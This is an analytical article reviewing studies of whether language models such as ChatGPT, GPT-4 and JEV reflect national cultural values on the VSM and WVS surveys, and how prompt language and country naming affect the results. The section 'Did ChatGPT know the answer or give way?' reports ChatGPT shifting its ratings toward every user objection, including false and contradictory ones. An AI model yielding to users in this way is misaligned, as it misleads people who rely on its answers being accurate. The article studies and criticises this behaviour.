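China's scores differed by an average of 59 points per dimension between English and Chinese, even though language appears to have mattered least for China by the looser standard. The difference was this large because the five questions on which the answers clearly differed included those on interesting work, respected jobs and happiness, which all carry large weights.

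Rewording the English prompt moved China's scores even more, by an average of 65 points. For example, when answering for "an average Chinese", ChatGPT agreed that organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses (1.5), but it disagreed when asked about "the Chinese culture setting" (4.5). That change alone lowered China's power distance score by 75 points. The statement is easy to misread because people who dislike having two bosses have to agree with it. ChatGPT also switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it when the language changed from English to Japanese or Spanish.

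Across China, Germany, Japan and Spain, the new English wording changed the scores by an average of 44 points, and the switch of language changed them by 45. Cao and colleagues recorded only one answer for each question and prompt, and did not measure how much the answers varied when the same question and prompt were repeated. Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore be due to chance.

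### The correlations and the conclusions

The next table gives the rank correlations that Cao and colleagues found between ChatGPT's scores and the published ones.

| Country | English, "average person" | Local language | English, "culture setting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | – | 0.41 |
| China | −0.77 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Germany | −0.66 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
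| Spain | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

They concluded that ChatGPT aligned best with American culture and adapted less well to the others. They also noted that alignment was generally better in the local language, and the coefficient is higher in that language for all four countries. None of the coefficients in the table is statistically significant. They attributed this to the difficulty of reaching significance with such measures. They calculated all the coefficients with the two swapped labels. When Masoud and colleagues gave the VSM to later models, GPT-4 adapted well to Chinese settings but had trouble with American culture.

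Their other main conclusion was that English prompts flatten cultural differences and pull the answers towards American culture. The flattening is slight. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among China, Japan, Germany and Spain averaged 70 points in English and 77 in the local languages.

ChatGPT's scores for China, Germany and Japan were closer to its scores for the United States in English than in each country's own language. For China, the average distance was 23 points in English and 60 in Chinese. For Germany, it was 23 in English and 53 in German, and for Japan, it was 43 in English and 73 in Japanese. For Spain, the distance was larger in English, at 38 points, than in Spanish, at 15.

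Cao and colleagues acknowledge that language is an imperfect stand-in for culture, especially where people speak several languages, as in the United States. This affects the comparison with American answers, because they asked about Americans only in English. When ChatGPT's English answers about Germans resemble its answers about Americans, it may be treating Germans like Americans, or the resemblance may come from the shared English wording and scale. Asking about Americans in German, Chinese or Japanese would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

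The other limit they mention is that the survey may have been in ChatGPT's training data. If the published scores were there too, ChatGPT could have repeated them without any wider understanding of the countries. Its answers in English show little sign of this, since they ranked China as the most individualist of the five countries, while the published scores rank it as the least.

### Free time in Japan and interesting work in China

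Cao and colleagues use two questions to illustrate the effect of language. For Japan, they chose the question about home life, on which ChatGPT's rating was two steps lower in Japanese than in English. To explain its rating in English, ChatGPT cited work-life balance and *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living rather than for free time. In Japanese it gave a more specific reason, that people often put time with family ahead of time for themselves.

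For China, the researchers chose interesting work. In English, ChatGPT answered that interesting work was "of utmost importance", without giving any reasons. In Chinese, it wrote that interesting work was not among the most important values, and that a challenging job, personal improvement and contributing to family and society mattered more. It concluded that people might consider interesting work 一般重要 (of average importance) or 较重要 (fairly important). The researchers scored this as 3. "Fairly important" is not one of the five options, but it suggests a slightly stronger preference than that score.

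A University of Copenhagen press release, *ChatGPT promotes American norms and values* (2023), misreported this example. It said that ChatGPT had called interesting work "of little importance" when asked in Chinese. That would have been answer 4, for which the Chinese questionnaire uses a different phrase, 不太重要 (not very important). The mistake comes from the paper's opening diagram, which translates 一般重要的 as "Of little importance". The score of 3 in the paper's results is right, or at most half a point too high, so the real gap between the languages was about two steps on the scale, not three.

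The press release also said that the answer in Chinese fitted actual Chinese values better. This is an inference from China's low individualism score, not from Chinese people's answers to the question. ChatGPT's answer in English was hardly specific to Americans, since it gave interesting work a 1 for Americans, Chinese and Japanese, and 1.5 for Germans and Spaniards.

In comments to the University of Copenhagen, the researchers went well beyond the paper. Daniel Hershcovich called ChatGPT "a kind of cultural imperialist tool", though perhaps an unintentional one, and recommended models developed locally with local data. Laura Cabello warned that it could distort the message of a text it summarised, or lead to decisions that go against a user's values when organisations use it to manage cases. Both concerns are reasonable, and the GPT-3 summaries lend some support to the one about distortion,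 but 24 multiple-choice questions about average people don't test either concern.

### Did ChatGPT know the answer or give way?

In a final experiment, Cao and colleagues argued with ChatGPT about how important interesting work is in China. When they asked the question in English again, ChatGPT wavered between "very important" and "of utmost importance". They scored this as 1.5, compared with 1 in their main results.

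The user then told ChatGPT that it was wrong, and that Chinese people cared more about challenge, ability and contributing to family and society. ChatGPT lowered its rating to 2.5. Next, the user mentioned a Chinese friend who thought interesting work was of very little or no importance, and ChatGPT raised the rating to 3.5. Finally, the user insisted that ChatGPT was "totally wrong" and that interesting work was of utmost importance to the average Chinese person. ChatGPT agreed and changed its rating to 1.

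The researchers regarded the first objection as correct, the friend's opinion as irrelevant and the last claim as false. They concluded that ChatGPT could adjust quickly to correct information and resist irrelevant remarks, but tended to accept falsehoods. Their scores don't support the conclusion about irrelevant remarks. After the remark about the friend, ChatGPT moved a full point towards the friend's opinion and attributed the change to "the updated information you provided".

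The "correct" information is also less reliable than that label suggests, because it is a close English translation of what ChatGPT had written when asked in Chinese. The researchers were using one of its answers to correct another, and the conversation included no survey results.

Compliance explains the whole exchange better than knowledge does. ChatGPT moved towards the user's position all three times, even though the first and last objections contradicted each other and at least one of them had to be wrong. It may still have known something about Chinese attitudes to work, but this conversation could not show whether it did. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask questions with known survey answers, raise true and false objections with equal force, and see whether ChatGPT gave way more readily to the true ones.

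## Did the 2023 test show that ChatGPT fits American culture best?

The 2023 test did not show that ChatGPT fits American culture best. The claim rests mainly on a rank correlation of 0.70 between the published American scores and ChatGPT's six dimension scores when it answered in English about an average American. This was the highest of the 14 coefficients that Cao and colleagues calculated between ChatGPT and people. However, the number depends on constants that nobody knows, six scores are too few to support it, and errors in the printed scores hide a higher coefficient for China. The result is easy to check because Cao and colleagues printed every recorded answer and *Dimension data matrix* offers the published scores for download.

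### How the figure of 0.70 comes about

A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their size. The table ranks the American scores from highest to lowest, with ChatGPT's scores for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance under the right labels. Tied scores each get the average of their ranks.

| Dimension | Published score | Rank | ChatGPT's score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
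| Individualism | 91 | 1 | 35 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 2 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| Masculinity | 62 | 3 | 35 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 4 | −40 | 5 | 1 |
| Power distance | 40 | 5 | 17.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | 6 | −60 | 6 | 0 |

For six scores, the coefficient is 1 − 6*S*/210, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With the correct labels, *S* is 5.5 and the coefficient is 0.84. Swapping the two labels, as the paper does, raises *S* to 10.5 and lowers the coefficient to the printed 0.70. For China in English, the same calculation gives −0.71 with the correct labels and the printed −0.77 with the swapped ones.

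This method reproduces all 14 printed coefficients, so the swap clearly affected the results and not just the layout of a table. The next table adds corrected values, which are newly calculated from the recorded answers and do not appear in the paper.

| Country | English, printed | English, corrected | Local language, printed | Local language, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.84 | – | – |
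| China | −0.77 | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.89 | 0.32 | −0.70 |

Using the right labels raises the American coefficient, but it raises China's coefficient for questions in Chinese more, from 0.54 to 0.71. Correcting the individualism score from −17.5 to −52.5 raises China's coefficient further, to 0.89. By the paper's own measure, ChatGPT's answers therefore fitted China best, provided the questions were in Chinese. Spain's coefficient for questions in English drops from slightly positive to strongly negative.

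It would be just as wrong to conclude that ChatGPT fits Chinese culture best, because the measure itself is unsound.

### Other constants, other winners

Each dimension has its own constant, so the order of a country's six scores is arbitrary. Even in surveys of people, the American scores of 91 for individualism and 68 for indulgence do not mean that Americans are more individualist than indulgent.

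Adding 100 to ChatGPT's masculinity and long-term orientation scores for every country would not change the gaps between countries. But it would lower the American coefficient in English from 0.84 to 0.26 and raise the Chinese one from −0.71 to 0.14.

Smaller constants that bring all the scores between 0 and 100 have the same effect as adding 100. For ChatGPT's English answers, one such set is 50 for power distance, 10 for individualism, 25 for masculinity, 90 for uncertainty avoidance, 70 for long-term orientation and 20 for indulgence. With these constants, the coefficient is 0.60 for Japan, 0.26 for the United States, −0.09 for China, −0.43 for Germany and −0.72 for Spain, so the same answers would support the claim that ChatGPT fits Japanese culture best.

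China's figure of 0.89 in Chinese is no more robust. It stays high under both of these changes, but adding 100 to the individualism and indulgence scores instead would reduce it to −0.03.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn call correlations across dimensions "not meaningful" because of the constants. However, their review of earlier research repeats the finding about American culture without raising this objection.

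The diagrams in the 2023 paper make the problem harder to notice. They overlay the outline of ChatGPT's profile on that of each country's published profile. For clarity, Cao and colleagues adjusted the range of ChatGPT's scores to match the published scores. The adjustment makes the outlines look comparable, but it can't recover the missing constants.

### Six scores are too few

Even if the constants were known, a rank correlation based on six scores would be weak evidence. Six scores can be ordered in 720 ways. If ChatGPT's order were unrelated to the published one, 24 of those 720 orders, or 3.3%, would still give a coefficient of 0.886 or more in either direction. The next lower possible value, 0.829, does not pass the usual 5% significance test. ChatGPT therefore has to reproduce the published order almost perfectly for the result to be significant.

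The printed American coefficient is well short of statistical significance. Its p-value is 0.12, which means about one random order in eight would give a coefficient at least as far from zero. China's coefficient in English, −0.77, has a p-value of 0.07, so the paper's strongest correlation between ChatGPT's answers and people's is negative. The only significant coefficient in the table, 0.93 for Spain, compares ChatGPT's answers about Spaniards in English with its answers in Spanish, not with people's answers.

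After the corrections, two coefficients reach the significance threshold, China's in Chinese and Spain's in English, but Spain's has the wrong sign. With 14 coefficients, the chance of at least one such result would be more than one in three even if all the orders were random and independent. Significance is hard to reach here, as Cao and colleagues mention, and that is a good reason not to rank the countries by these coefficients.

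Asking ChatGPT each question more often would make its six scores more reliable, but there would still be only six of them.

### Comparing countries on the same dimension

Subtracting one country's score from another's on the same dimension avoids the problem, because the constants cancel. The table compares the published differences between China and the United States with those in ChatGPT's answers.

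| Dimension | Published scores, China minus US | ChatGPT in English | ChatGPT in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +40 | +20 | +72.5 |
| Individualism | −71 | +17.5 | −87.5 |
| Masculinity | +4 | −35 | −17.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −16 | +32.5 | −7.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +61 | +20 | +80 |
| Indulgence | −44 | −15 | −95 |

In English, ChatGPT got the direction of the difference between the two countries right on three dimensions and wrong on the other three, including individualism, where the published gap is widest. In Chinese, it got only masculinity wrong, a dimension on which the two countries hardly differ.

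There are 24 such comparisons with the United States across China, Germany, Japan and Spain. When the prompts asked about an average person in each country and were written in English, ChatGPT's answers had the right direction in 14 comparisons, the wrong direction in 8, and no difference in 2. In the local languages, 18 were right, 4 were wrong and 2 showed no difference. With the reworded English prompt about a "culture setting", 13 were right and 11 were wrong.

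These counts are less impressive than they look, because all 24 comparisons use the same American scores. Of the five countries, the United States has the highest published scores for individualism and indulgence and the lowest for long-term orientation. A model that got only these three facts right would score 12 out of 24 without distinguishing between the other four countries. In English, 10 of ChatGPT's 14 correct answers were on these three dimensions. On the other three dimensions, it was right four times and wrong seven times.

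A fairer test compares every country with every other one. This gives 59 comparisons, excluding the one between China and Germany on masculinity because their published scores are equal. The next table shows how often the comparisons involving each country had the right direction. All the American answers are in English.

| Comparisons involving | English, "average person" | Local language | English, "culture setting" |
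|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| China | 8 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Germany | 9 of 23 | 13 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Japan | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Spain | 10 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| All comparisons | 26 of 59 | 40 of 59 | 38 of 59 |

The first column shows the part of the 2023 claim that holds up. When the English prompts used phrases like "an average Chinese", ChatGPT placed Americans correctly relative to other nations more often than it placed anyone else, and this result doesn't depend on the constants. But when the other countries' answers were in the local languages, the United States led Spain by only one comparison. When the English prompts used phrases like "the Chinese culture setting" instead, the United States came last. The American advantage depends too much on the wording to be described as a property of the model.

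The bottom row is more informative. With the original English prompt, which produced the headline result, ChatGPT was right 26 times and wrong 27 times, about what chance would give. It did much better in the local languages, with 40 right and 15 wrong. It also did much better with the reworded English prompt, with 38 right and 20 wrong, which suggests that English itself was not the obstacle. The results are similar without the 11 comparisons in which the published scores differ by five points or less: 22 right and 22 wrong for the original prompt, 34 and 10 for the local languages, and 33 and 15 for the reworded prompt.

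Each column is based on just 30 scores, which come from one recorded answer per question and country, so the results are not 59 independent tests. A single coding decision can change a result. For example, if the American answer about doing a service to a friend were recorded as 1.5 instead of 1, the United States and China would no longer differ in long-term orientation in English. In the local-language column, differences between the translations may also look like differences between countries.

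The published scores are also imperfect. A gap between two countries' scores may partly reflect whom the researchers surveyed and when, and using the newer scores from The Culture Factor could change some of the counts.

### Right direction, wrong size

Counting only the direction of differences treats a gap of two points like a gap of 70. Asseri and Asseri took the size of the gaps into account when they gave the VSM to JEV, a model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They compared Saudi Arabia with the United States and combined the differences on all six dimensions into one discrepancy score. The score is 0% if the model's differences match the published ones exactly and 100% if the model gives the same answers for both countries. JEV's discrepancy in English was 62%, although its answers generally moved in the right direction.

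On this measure, ChatGPT's 2023 answers about China score 108% in English and 62% in Chinese. The 108% means that ChatGPT's description in English of how Chinese people differ from Americans was slightly worse than assuming they don't differ at all. The answers about Spain also improved in the local language, from 161% in English to 78% in Spanish.

Asking in the local language increased the discrepancy from 84% to 161% for Germany and from 109% to 137% for Japan. ChatGPT got the direction of more differences right, but it made the differences too large. In Japanese, for example, it put Japan 75 points above the United States on power distance, compared with 14 points in the published scores. Much of the German result comes from the improbable answer that Germans are "never" happy. If that answer had been "sometimes", the discrepancy would have been 105%.

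The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that alignment is generally better in the local language. ChatGPT's answers in that language usually ranked the countries more accurately, but they showed more accurately how much a country differs from the United States only for China and Spain.

### Did English flatten the differences?

Readers can also check the other main conclusion, that English prompts reduce the cultural differences in ChatGPT's answers, without knowing the constants. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores among China, Germany, Japan and Spain.

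| Dimension | Published scores | English, "average person" | Local language | English, "culture setting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 45 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Individualism | 47 | 52.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Masculinity | 53 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 62 | 72.5 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Long-term orientation | 40 | 52.5 | 40 | 132.5 |
| Indulgence | 20 | 90 | 95 | 120 |
| Average | 44.5 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 92.9 |

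The gap is the same for the first English prompt and the local languages on two dimensions. In the local languages, it is slightly larger on indulgence and smaller on long-term orientation. Most of the difference in the averages comes from individualism, and that difference depends on China's corrected score. With the printed score of −17.5, the gap on individualism would also be the same, and the average for the local languages would be 71, compared with 70 for English.

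The reworded English prompt produced the widest gaps of all, averaging 93 points. If English flattened cultural differences, both English prompts should have narrowed the gaps. The individual answers show the same pattern. On an average question, the highest and lowest answers for the four countries were 1.0 steps apart with the first English prompt, 1.2 in the local languages and 1.25 with the reworded English prompt.

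Using English also did not always bring ChatGPT's answers closer to American ones. With the reworded prompt, its scores for China were on average 64 points away from its scores for the United States, compared with 60 when it answered about China in Chinese. This does not explain why the first wording brought the scores for China so close to those for the United States.

With all three prompts, the gaps between nations were larger than in the published scores. ChatGPT may have exaggerated these differences, but some exaggeration is inevitable when one reply is used to represent a whole sample.

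### A rank test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Masoud and colleagues avoided the problem of the constants by comparing rankings. They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, in English, to act like a person from a particular place, and averaged the answers to each question over five runs. They then ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries on each dimension and compared the order with the published one.

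The test used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of countries in the right and wrong order. With three countries there are three pairs, so tau is 1 if all are right, 0.33 if one is wrong, −0.33 if two are wrong and −1 if the order is reversed. Ties can produce other values, such as 0.82 or 0.

Averaged over the six dimensions, tau was −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did well on individualism, at 0.82, but reversed the order of the cultures on masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. GPT-4 did not get the full order right on any dimension, and its highest tau was 0.33. When the researchers named no country and used English, Chinese and Arabic to represent the three cultures, the averages were −0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4.

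They also calculated how often each model put a country in the wrong place. Random orders would do so 67% of the time.

| Country or region | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83% | 100% | 60% |
| China | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Arab countries | 67% | 100% | 80% |

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the opposite of the 2023 claim that ChatGPT fits American culture best. GPT-4 ranked the United States incorrectly on all six dimensions but ranked China correctly on four. Only Llama 2 did best on the United States, and the researchers could rank just five dimensions for that model.

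These results are also too few to establish a pattern. A model that ordered the three at random would have about a 9% chance of getting the United States wrong on all six dimensions and a 10% chance of getting China right on at least four. The test is sounder than the one from 2023, but it can't show that GPT-4 understands China better than the United States.

Masoud and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done well on China because developers had done less red-teaming in Chinese. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful replies so that developers can train the model to avoid them, and doing less of it might have left GPT-4 more willing to answer in Chinese. This is unlikely to explain the percentages in the table, since those came from English prompts.

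Asseri and Asseri repeated the rank test with JEV in 2026, using only Saudi Arabia and the United States. JEV put the two countries in the published order on four of the six dimensions, in both English and Arabic. One of its two errors was on masculinity, where the published scores are only two points apart. The other was on long-term orientation, where its answers gave Saudis a lower score than Americans, mainly because the Saudi answers placed more importance on doing a service to a friend and expressed more national pride. Coin tosses would get at least four of the six dimensions right about a third of the time.

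## Does the language of the question matter more than naming the country?

Naming the country matters more. Changing the language of a question changes a model's answers about as much as naming a country does, but the changes are much less related to how people in the relevant countries answer. An English question that names the country usually works about as well as one in the local language, and better on some measures.

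The 2023 test could not show whether language matters more than naming the country, because Cao and colleagues named a nationality or culture in every prompt. They asked about the Japanese in both English and Japanese, but never asked a question in Japanese that didn't mention them. To separate the two influences, a researcher needs at least three kinds of prompt: the local language alone, the local language with the country named, and English with the country named.

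### Ten models in eleven languages

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used all three in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They tested ten models between November 2024 and April 2025, including GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the French company Mistral's large model. They used one language for each of 11 countries: Brazil, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. The language-only prompts asked for a human's perspective without naming a nationality.

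Variation between countries is measured here as the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. For the WVS questions, it was 0.16 with language alone, 0.18 with an English country prompt and 0.20 with both the language and the country, compared with 0.21 for people. For the VSM questions, language alone produced more variation than an English country prompt, 0.21 against 0.15.

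More variation did not mean a better match with people. The next table shows how closely the models' results correlated with the survey results across countries, averaged over the ten models.

| Dimension or survey | Local language alone | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
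| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| All six VSM dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 23 WVS questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The English country prompt has the highest correlation in every row. On power distance and indulgence, changing only the prompt's language didn't help, but naming the country in an English prompt put the countries in roughly the right order. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn conclude that the differences caused by language are largely unrelated to the differences among people, and can hide the useful effect of naming the country.

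The averages hide large differences between models. On individualism, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.79 with the local language alone, 0.79 when the prompt also named the country, and 0.76 when an English prompt named the country. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would conclude that the local language was enough. For the Chinese model Qwen, the correlations under the same three conditions were −0.25, 0.14 and 0.84.

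Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did no significance tests, and with 11 countries a single correlation must reach about 0.60 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Their appendix also gives the second weight for individualism and masculinity as 25 instead of 35. If they used 25 to calculate the scores, the correlations in those two rows would change somewhat. The advantage of the English country prompt would remain, since it also appears on the other four dimensions and in the WVS.

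### China, Germany and Japan

The researchers also used the 23 WVS questions to compare the models' overall profiles with those of individual countries. By this measure, naming the country in a local-language prompt worked about as well as naming it in an English one.

| Country | Local language alone | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
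| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

**China.** Chinese people's answers were the hardest of the three to match. Models answering as a Chinese person came closer in Chinese than in English, but even in Chinese their answers resembled those of Japanese people (0.82) and Germans (0.76) more than those of Chinese people (0.53). When models answered in Chinese without being told to answer as a Chinese person, the gap between the scores for Germans (0.81) and Chinese people (0.38) was wider.

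The high figures for Germany are weak evidence that asking in German matters, because the models' answers resemble those of Germans in almost any language. Answers to questions in German matched the German profile less well than answers to questions in Chinese or in Dutch (0.83). Naming Germany in English raised the correlation to 0.85, but so did naming the Netherlands.

On some questions, naming the country moved the models' answers further from those of people who live there. Germans rated the importance of religion at 2.73 on average, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The models averaged 2.71 when asked in German without a country. When the prompt also asked for a German perspective, they averaged 3.07 in German and 3.28 in English, which made religion seem less important to Germans than it is.

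For Japan, writing the country prompt in Japanese instead of English raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.80. The effect was clearest on a question about whether casual sex is justifiable, which Japanese people rated 2.67 out of 10. The models' ratings were notably lower, and so closer to people's, when the prompt was in Japanese and named the nationality. Using Japanese without naming the nationality, or naming it in English, did not have the same effect.

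The finding that the local language adds nothing to a country prompt holds only on average across countries. The local language improved the Chinese and Japanese profiles but made the German one slightly worse. English was generally better for ranking countries on a single question or dimension.

### Spanish, and the lack of data on Spain

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did not include Spanish. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) does, but pairs it with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico rather than Spain. It covers newer models and 101 questions based on the WVS, asked in seven languages for 13 combinations of language and country.

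The researchers asked questions in the local language in four ways, one without a country and three that named one. In Spanish, for example, one prompt began "Soy de México" (I am from Mexico), another asked the model to answer as if it were from Mexico, and a third asked how someone from Mexico would answer. The researchers measured the gap between each answer and the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that gap compared with asking in English without a country. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

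| Model | Language alone | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if you are from ..." | "How ... would someone from ... answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question changed the answers, but it made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Changing only the language moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on the same scale, about half as far as asking about someone else's answer did (0.261).

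Even the largest reductions are modest compared with GPT-5.4's starting gap of about 0.34. But a single answer can't match a whole distribution unless everyone agrees. If 62% of Mexicans choose one of several unordered options and the model chooses it too, a gap of 0.38 remains. Gemini's figure also deserves less weight because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions about other people.

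The most effective wording for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen asks for a prediction about somebody else, much like the 2023 questions about "an average Japanese". It therefore also tests knowledge of a country more than values. Wedgwood and colleagues did not ask about Mexico or China in English, so we can't tell from their results whether English would have worked as well.

A widely spoken language can't stand for one culture. Only about one in ten native speakers of Spanish lives in Spain, and a question in Spanish that names no country gives a model no basis for telling Spain from Mexico or Argentina. English has the same problem. The researchers paired it with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. Asking how someone from the country would answer helped much more for Kenya than for Great Britain.

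Japanese is more closely tied to one country than German or Chinese, because nearly all its native speakers live in Japan. German is also spoken in Austria and much of Switzerland, and Chinese in Taiwan and Singapore. But Arora and colleagues found no significant match with the surveys, even though they chose languages spoken mostly in one country each. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asking in Japanese instead of another language raised the correlation with Japanese people's profile by only 0.08.

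GPT-5.4 also made mistakes about Latin America even when asked in Spanish. It placed Argentina and Colombia slightly above the world average for optimism about science and technology, but people in both countries were below it. It exaggerated how far Argentina exceeds the world average in support for gender equality.

The only evidence left for Spain is ChatGPT's answers from 2023, which gave a more accurate ranking of Spain in Spanish than in English. Both prompts named Spaniards, so these answers don't show what effect Spanish would have had without naming them.

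### English and Chinese

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues reported that the same model could express different values in English and Chinese, while its answers within one language were fairly consistent. They also found that a model's size mattered more than its family. The small, medium and large versions of Llama 2 differed more from one another than Llama 2 did from the French model Mixtral. Language therefore mattered in these early models, but answers that changed with the language did not necessarily move closer to Chinese people's answers.

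*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5, three older GPT models and two versions of DeepSeek with the VSM. The researchers asked every question in both English and Chinese, and in each language they asked it for "an average person", an average person from the United States and an average person from China. This design includes all the combinations of language and country that the 2023 test lacked. They collected 20 completed questionnaires for each combination, with the temperature set to 2 so that the answers would vary.

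Luther and Brown then added up the distances between the six models' scores and China's published scores. When the prompt named no country, the total was 1,350 in English and 1,145 in Chinese. Naming China reduced it to 948 in English and 1,059 in Chinese, so the English prompt that named China came closest to the published scores. These totals depend on constants that Luther and Brown chose so that the models' scores centred on 50.

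Subtracting the "American" score from the "Chinese" score avoids that problem. The next table shows the result for individualism, where the published difference is −71. The figures are newly calculated from the scores Luther and Brown printed. When only the language changes, the answers in Chinese represent China and the answers in English represent the United States.

| Model | Language alone | Countries named in English | Countries named in Chinese |
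|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | −92.75 | −50.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | −26.25 | −35 | −31.5 |
| GPT-4o | +33.25 | −8.75 | −14 |
| GPT-4 | −8.75 | −19.25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −40.25 | −63 | −31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7 | −45.5 | +17.5 |

When the prompts named the countries in English, all six models described Chinese people as less individualist than Americans. They also got the direction of the difference in indulgence right every time. When the prompts indicated the country through language alone, four models got the direction right on individualism and only two on indulgence.

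Over all six dimensions, the advantage of naming the country is smaller. With the countries named in English, 24 of the 36 comparisons (six models on six dimensions) had the right direction and 10 had the wrong one. With the countries named in Chinese, 21 were right and 12 wrong, and with the language alone, 20 were right and 14 wrong. The rest showed no difference. On uncertainty avoidance, with the countries named in English, five models portrayed Chinese people as more averse to uncertainty than Americans, contrary to the published scores, and the sixth, DeepSeek-V3, showed no difference.

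Language alone had little effect on GPT-5's scores. Those in English and Chinese differed by an average of 10 points per dimension, while naming China instead of the United States in English changed them by 58. With GPT-4.1, asking in Chinese almost eliminated the difference between the two countries in power distance. Its scores in English were 17.5 for Americans and 100 for Chinese people, but in Chinese they were 94.25 and 96.5.

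English isn't always better for the size of the differences, either. The JEV study measured this with a discrepancy score, where lower is better. With the countries named, GPT-5 scored 113% in English and 61% in Chinese, mainly because its English answers exaggerated some differences. DeepSeek-V3 scored 68% in English and 113% in Chinese. English gave the smaller discrepancy for four of the six models.

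### The question or the description of the person?

Translating a prompt usually changes the language of both the description of the respondent and the survey question. GPT-4.1's answers on power distance suggest that the language of the question can matter a great deal, but Luther and Brown never mixed languages within a prompt, so they couldn't test the two parts separately.

In September 2026, Asseri and Asseri gave JEV descriptions of 12 Saudis and 12 Americans, matched by age and gender. They combined English and Arabic descriptions with English and Arabic questions, and measured how much of the published difference between the two countries appeared in JEV's answers. A score of 100% means the answers differed by the full published amount in the published direction. Errors in other directions don't lower the score.

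| | Question in English | Question in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Description in English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Description in Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Putting the question in Arabic reduced the share by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with only 3.9 points for the description (confidence interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 1.5). JEV could therefore use "a young female from Saudi Arabia" about equally well in both languages, and the Arabic version of the questions weakened the national difference.

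For two statements, the difference between JEV's Saudis and its Americans almost disappeared in Arabic. In English, the Saudis agreed more than the Americans that organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, by 0.30 points on the five-point scale, and that nobody should break the rules, by 0.54 points. In Arabic, the differences were 0.00 and 0.06.

The VSM's agree-or-disagree statements also produced inconsistent answers in other studies. In 2023, ChatGPT switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the statement about having two bosses when the language changed. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, responses to the statements about managers who lack precise answers and about persistent effort varied three to four times as much between countries when the questions were in local languages as when an English prompt named the country. Differences this large are more likely to come from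 the wording than from national values.

Asseri and Asseri also used language as a proxy for country. When the prompt didn't describe the respondent, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV toward the Saudi scores on only one of the six dimensions, individualism. With the other versions of the prompt, the switch did so on three or four dimensions, about as many as expected by chance.

The experiment used a single Arabic translation, so it can't separate the effect of Arabic from that of the translator's choices. Repeating it with several independent translations would show whether the loss persists. The experiment also covers only one unusual model and one pair of countries.

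### Why English may work as well

The simplest explanation is that English keeps the questions constant. When a researcher asks about China, Germany and Japan in English, only the country's name changes, so any difference in the answers must come from that name or from chance. In the local languages, the wording of the question and the scale changes too, so a difference caused by an odd phrase can look like a national trait. The JEV results directly support this explanation.

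Models may also store and retrieve comparative knowledge about cultures better in English, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suggest. This is plausible because people who write about Japanese attitudes in English are often explaining them to outsiders, and compare Japan with other countries. Someone writing in Japanese for Japanese readers has less reason to say what is typically Japanese. English texts about Hofstede's scores may also help.

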